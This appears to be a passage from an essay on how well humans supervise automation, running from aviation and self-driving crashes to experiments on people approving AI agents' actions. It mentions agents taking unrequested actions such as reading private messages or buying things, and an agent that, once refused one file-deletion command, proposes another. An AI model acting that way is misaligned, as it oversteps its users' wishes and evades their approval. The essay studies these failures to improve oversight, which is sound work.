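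The crashes prove that the assumption was unsafe for MCAS, but they cannot show how often it fails elsewhere. Boeing said it used the same assumptions about pilots for flight controls on all its models. Pilots may usually respond well enough, or the other systems may fail less often or have less authority.

The Boeing Max crashes also had other causes. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019). The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor and that the mechanics who installed it did not catch the error. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) also cites a lack of proper pilot training. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, told Congress about shortcomings in Boeing's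 design process and safety culture.

Oversight also failed. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, and the regulators' panel heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who did this work. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that presenting MCAS as a new function might increase the "certification and training impact". On the morning that Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, a company pilot asked the FAA to remove the system from the pilots' manual. An FAA official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

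Boeing replied that it had told regulators about the low-speed version many times and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the House report, so its judgments deserve some caution, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails.

### Nagoya, Air France 447 and Tempe

At Nagoya in 1994, the pilot pushed the nose down without cancelling the autopilot's command to climb, and the autopilot countered by moving the stabilizer. The aircraft pitched up and stalled, killing 264 people. Designers should therefore test what happens when a supervisor intervenes without cancelling the automation's goal. Experimenters who counted any firm movement of the controls as a successful takeover would miss this failure.

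In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes on Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic at night, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. The NTSB cites the accident because the messages on the display did not help the crew connect the fault with the right procedure. A realistic test of a return to manual control should begin without warning and leave the fault that caused the return in place.

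In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her more than 5 seconds earlier, but its software did not correctly predict her path. The safety driver, who was supervising the car and had little to do until the last few seconds, had been looking down at a phone. US investigators named this distraction as the probable cause, and also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

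In the essay *In, On, and Out of the Loop*, NASA researcher Barshi (2024) advises supervisors to maintain "proper paranoia", the awareness that even very reliable automation may misbehave at any minute. The advice is reasonable but hard to follow when nothing happens for hours, so an organization that relies on a person's attention has to check that the person is paying attention. Such checks would not have been enough on the Swedish test track, where drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle.

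### Drivers who supervise their own cars

Unlike Uber's driver, who was an employee with a single job, owners of partly automated cars supervise them without an employer watching, and there are far more of these owners. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least 5 seconds. The agency concluded that Tesla's system did too little to keep drivers engaged, given how much of the driving it let the car do.

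Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger controls and warnings. The regulator then opened another investigation into whether the changes worked, partly because cars with the new software had also crashed.

These findings are good evidence that some drivers stop supervising, but they do not show how often, because nobody counted the occasions when drivers braked in time. The 211 crashes are consistent with drivers catching about 90% of the hazards, if they prevented 2,000 similar crashes, or 99.9%, if they prevented 200,000.

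The crash count is incomplete too. Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or a similar device went off, and the regulator noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. Known crashes per mile would not show whether the system is safe, because people use driver assistance heavily on motorways, where crashes per mile are less common anyway. A fair comparison needs similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads without the system.

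### When many driverless cars ask for help

Remote employees may advise a driverless taxi when its software is uncertain how to proceed. In 2023, the American company Cruise said that its cars were receiving such assistance 2% to 4% of the time, and that it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. On average, each assistant would therefore have between 0.3 and 0.8 cars to help at any moment. That workload looks manageable if the cars need help independently of one another.

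On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Cars belonging to Waymo, another driverless taxi company, stopped in the streets and added to the congestion. Waymo said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but the requests for confirmation came in a spike, and the backlog delayed some answers.

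Many cars therefore did ask for help at about the same time, although Waymo did not say in its explanation how many were waiting at once. With staffing like Cruise's, a failure that made a fifth of the cars ask for help together would give each assistant three or four requests instead of fewer than one. An experiment that sends requests to an assistant at random intervals would not produce this situation. Testers need to include events that affect the whole fleet and measure how long the last car in the queue waits.

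The cars in San Francisco at least detected that they needed help, and most could wait for it safely. However, a stopped car can cause harm by blocking a fire engine.

### Interventions that nobody records

A successful intervention usually attracts no attention, unlike Waymo's backlog, which everyone on the street could see. One example is the Lion Air flight before the first crash, on which the captain controlled the problem without understanding how its symptoms were connected. After landing, he reported the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light. According to KNKT, he did not report the shaking column, the runaway stabilizer or his use of the cutout switches, and the switches were back in their normal position. An engineer flushed the air-pressure lines, tested the system and released the aircraft for its next flight, on which it crashed.

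Investigators learned the details from the crashed aircraft's flight recorder, which also held data from the earlier flight. If a mechanic had replaced the sensor that night, the captain's rescue might never have appeared in any record of MCAS failures.

It is impossible to calculate a catch rate from the three known flights, because crews who recovered were less likely to come to anyone's attention than crews who crashed. One of the three crews saved the aircraft. If ten other crews had done the same unnoticed, the true rate would have been 11 out of 13, or 85%. There is no evidence that they did, but accident files would look much the same if they had.

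Boeing's records of a related problem contain 27 cases between 2001 and 2018 in which a 737's stall warning shook the column during or shortly after takeoff. Eighteen crews returned to the airport, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and one outcome is unknown. The Lion Air captain's decision to fly on was therefore unusual. The records do not show how many cases went unreported, and the captain himself did not mention the shaking column in his logbook entry.

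Hindsight also distorts the evidence. The crews had several alerts to interpret and no message that pointed to MCAS, so the cutout switches were a less obvious answer than they seem now that the cause is known. The engineers' 2016 emails likewise read as clear warnings because readers now know which worries were justified. The House investigation collected about 600,000 pages, and large engineering projects produce many concerns that come to nothing. Judging whether Boeing generally handled concerns badly would require a sample chosen without regard to what happened later. The 2012 simulator result, however, was alarming even at the time, because one of two pilots had a catastrophic outcome.

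Operators could make service records much more useful by automatically logging every takeover, including the successful ones, along with the hours or miles of automated operation. They would also need to review a random sample of uneventful periods for unnoticed errors, because a log of takeovers omits cases where someone should have intervened but did not.

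## Studies of people supervising AI agents

An AI agent is a system with tools for acting, such as running code, sending messages or buying things. Its supervisor states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the steps. Every command, approval and interruption passes through a computer that can log it, so AI agents can supply records that are scarce for aircraft and cars.

The supervisor of a power plant has procedures and a known set of alarms. An AI agent may receive a request that nobody has made before, so its supervisor often has no normal state to compare its behavior with. But the agent's supervisor usually has more time, because many of the agent's actions can wait for review and people can undo most of them afterwards. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, found that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled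 agent actions appeared irreversible.

Even with enough time, a supervisor may not be able to judge an action by looking at it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a customer list and to email an outside supplier, but doing both may leak the list. A request to approve the email would look harmless on its own.

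One person may also run several agents. If each agent needs a 30-second decision every five minutes, ten agents take up all of the supervisor's time. The experiments below mostly concern one person with one agent, so they provide little evidence about how many agents a person can handle.

### Seven ways to intervene in automated research

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, compared seven patterns of human input to a system that turns a research idea into a finished paper. The system works through 23 stages, including searching the literature, designing and running an experiment, and writing up the results. They ran it on ten machine-learning topics under each pattern and scored the papers from 1 to 10, counting a score of 5 or more as acceptance.

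| Mode | Where human input arrived | Valid papers | Average quality | Accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Auto | Nowhere | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | Three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | Three early stages | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | Three late stages | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | The same three early and three late stages | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
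| Step-by-Step | All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot had the best average. Liu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 87.5% for it, but that excludes the two topics on which it produced no valid paper. Over all ten topics, CoPilot had seven accepted papers, Step-by-Step had five, and Full-Auto had two.

One topic shows how a well-placed comment can help. The system had to compare methods of cross-validation, which tests a model on data it has not seen. In Full-Auto mode, all eight methods gave results of zero, and the system wrote a paper about them anyway. In CoPilot mode, the human input included an instruction to check that the methods produced different results, and the resulting paper contained a real comparison.

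Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted intervention consistently does better than either Full-Auto or Step-by-Step. Their results support this only for CoPilot, one of five selective modes. All five had higher average quality than Full-Auto, but the other four scored slightly below Step-by-Step. Choosing the right moments to intervene seems to matter more than intervening less often.

Scripts simulated all the human input, so nobody could get tired, overlook a problem or approve something without reading it. The experiment measures how much good advice helps at different stages if someone gives it. It cannot show whether a real supervisor would notice that eight results were all zero.

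The poor result for Step-by-Step is also puzzling. Each mode received the same input at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had CoPilot's advice at those six stages, plus approvals at the others. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise. The result could also be due to chance, because the system's output varies from run to run. In a separate test, the researchers ran the fully automatic version three times per topic and kept the best paper. These papers averaged 5.62 for quality, higher than Step-by-Step scored with input at every stage, although Step-by-Step had only one attempt per topic.

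The paper also reports inconsistent intervention counts. Its table lists 6 for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, while the text gives 19 and 29. Step-by-Step has more in both cases, but the benefit per intervention cannot be calculated reliably from these figures.

### Editing plans and choosing when to check

Experiments with live participants give less encouraging results. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as making payments and booking flights. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent's actions as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

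Editing helped when a plan had a flaw that people could fix. In one task, the agent put two actions into a single step and then missed one of the transactions. Nobody who had to accept this plan got a correct result, compared with 10% to 13% of those who could edit it. But when the original plan was perfect, editing made it worse on average. In one such task, the share of correct results fell from about 92% to 79%.

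In a task where the agent tended to choose the wrong itinerary, correcting it during execution raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%. Over all six tasks, however, people who could intervene in both planning and execution got 56% of the results right, compared with 54% for people who could not intervene at all. Intervening also increased people's workload and did not make them better at judging when to trust the agent. Most participants trusted the plans for the three riskier tasks, although all of those plans were flawed.

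The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so these success rates are out of date. The harm from editing good plans may be more relevant now, because a better agent produces more plans that need no changes.

A supervisor who does not want to approve every step still has to decide when to check. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated this as a scheduling problem. Each check takes time, but an early mistake that nobody notices spoils all the later steps. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, an agent completes n steps without error with probability pⁿ. In their image-editing task, p was 0.91 and n was 12, so

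0.91¹² ≈ 0.32

and about two runs in three would contain a mistake.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 2 of a 12-step task. If the supervisor checks only at the end, the agent performs all 12 steps and then repeats 11 of them, for a total of 23. If the supervisor checks after step 4, the agent repeats only steps 2 to 4, for a total of 15. If the mistake comes at step 12, the early check saves no steps. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that finds the checkpoints with the lowest expected time, given the agent's accuracy and how long it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo the affected steps.

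They compared these checkpoints with a single check at the end by having 48 people supervise simulated agents on shopping, image-editing and video-game tasks. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

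The experiment had no condition in which people approved every step, so it does not show that selective checks are better than constant ones. Six of each person's seven trials also contained a mistake, which favours checking. If each step succeeded 99% of the time, an agent would finish 12 steps without error in 89% of runs, and most checks would only cause delay. But this model measures only time, and for a task that could wipe a database, a check may be worthwhile even if it almost never finds a mistake.

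### What people approve

Permission prompts are the most common form of step-by-step control. The agent pauses and asks the user to allow or deny an action, as at level 5 of the ten-point scale. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three kinds of permission system on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

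One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| Average per person | Approve everything | Automated review | Own rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
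| Permission prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, mainly because they set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The automated reviewer referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, but people approved them 46% of the time.

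Some approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided on each action individually, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would probably welcome, while only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. Yan also extended recruitment for the group with rules after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The experiment is stronger evidence that people seldom commit to firm rules than that writing rules makes them careless.

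*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports the largest experiment on permission prompts. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and in auto mode a classifier, rather than the user, reviews its actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to code in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

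Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

Each person faced only one surprise and the sample was large, so this design avoids a common weakness of failure experiments. The 95% margin of error is about two percentage points either way. However, the participants were testers in an artificial environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic was also evaluating a feature it wanted to promote. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how often the classifier blocked safe ones.

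The results also indicate that a person would add little to the classifier. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If both the person and the classifier had to approve each command, the combined catch rate would be 89.6%, barely higher than with the classifier alone. People therefore helped least with the commands that most needed a second check, though six cases are too few for a precise estimate.

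### How experienced users supervise

Usage data come from real projects, but nobody assigns users to conditions, so the data cannot show what causes a pattern. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns for users with around 10 sessions to about 9% for more experienced ones. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

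Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. The explanation is plausible, but there are others. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users may not have changed the setting yet. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. People who dislike working this way may also stop before they reach 750 sessions.

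More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), but 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. The data do not include the mistakes that users failed to interrupt, so the share of mistakes they caught cannot be calculated.

The agent can also stop and ask the user for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. As with a car's takeover requests, such requests do not help when the agent does not detect its mistake.

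In later figures from Anthropic, users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed but only 3% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a 97% approval rate does not by itself prove carelessness, and users may reject plans for reasons of taste. Still, the difference is consistent with the results of the experiment with testers and suggests that users exercise more judgment when deciding the direction of the work.

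Many users had already given the agent more authority. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans, so these patterns may not continue.

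Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied software practitioners through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. Participants said that their decisions about an agent's requests depended on the action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. They also said that trust and time pressure affected how closely they scrutinized requests. These are self-reports, and people may describe more careful habits than they have. One recommendation, which would be easy to test, is to let users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, an agent that is refused one command for deleting a file can propose another.

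### Gates, switches and Article 14

The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into four risk levels according to their purpose and potential impact on people (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025, *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence*). Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. An agent's legal status therefore depends on what people use it for as well as how much it can do alone.

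Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that effective oversight is different from being a required step in a decision. They call a person's role constitutive if the process cannot produce a result without that person, as when an agent waits for approval. The role is corrective if the process runs by itself and the person can stop or change it. These roles correspond to management by consent and management by exception, respectively.

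Supervisors can exercise corrective control at different times. A user who interrupts Claude Code corrects it as it works, while a manager who reviews last week's logs can only change what it does next. Someone who sets limits in advance shapes future decisions without watching each one. Yan's participants could do this by writing rules, but by choosing "ask" they mostly went back to approving actions one at a time.

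For Baum and Laux, a human overseer must have a corrective role and be prepared and able to monitor the system, intervene and substantially reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" without thinking is necessary to the process but does not oversee it. One person may both take part in the process and oversee it, but taking part can make it harder to judge the process from outside.

The distinction is useful because it separates a person's role from what they achieve in it. It does not show that switches work better than gates, since a careful approver may reduce risk more than a bored monitor. Anthropic's testers did poorly as gates, but the Volvo drivers who hit an obstacle and the safety driver in Tempe failed in a corrective role.

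The effectiveness of oversight is hard to test. Baum and Laux note that nobody has an objective standard for "safe enough", and that effectiveness depends on the technology, the individual and the context. In Anthropic's experiment, a compliance test early in a session would have measured a catch rate of about 17%, and a test of the same product after 50 prompts would have measured about 5%. A regulator would have to specify the length of the test and the kind of error as well as a pass mark.

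Responsibility is split between the company that develops a system, which can test its interface, and the organization that uses it, which chooses the staff, their training and their other duties. A good result in the developer's laboratory may therefore not hold in an understaffed office. It is also unclear whether the person has to be effective or only the whole arrangement. A classifier and a person together might catch 90% of dangerous commands even if the person contributed almost nothing.

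### When the human role is only nominal

An organization can mention a human role without showing that it reduces errors. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, name this practice after greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. They argue that the phrase "human in the loop" reassures people while hiding what the human does, and that it may help organizations avoid accountability.

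Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organization that adds a person to the process may therefore weaken the rights of those affected, even if that person approves everything.

Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. It found that people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Losses also tended to occur when the AI was better than the person. This is a good reason to doubt that adding a human always helps, but a supervisor who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be valuable if they prevent a rare disaster.

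Their objection to the word "loop" is less convincing for agents. They say that decision systems, unlike robots, contain no real loop because the result does not return to the source of the information. That may be true of a program that scores loan applications, but an agent that runs a command, reads the result and chooses its next command closes a loop in much the sense that Sheridan described. Their demand for evidence of what the person changes is more useful. For an agent, a company could measure this by inserting harmless test errors into ordinary work and counting how many the supervisor stops, and how many sound actions the supervisor blocks.
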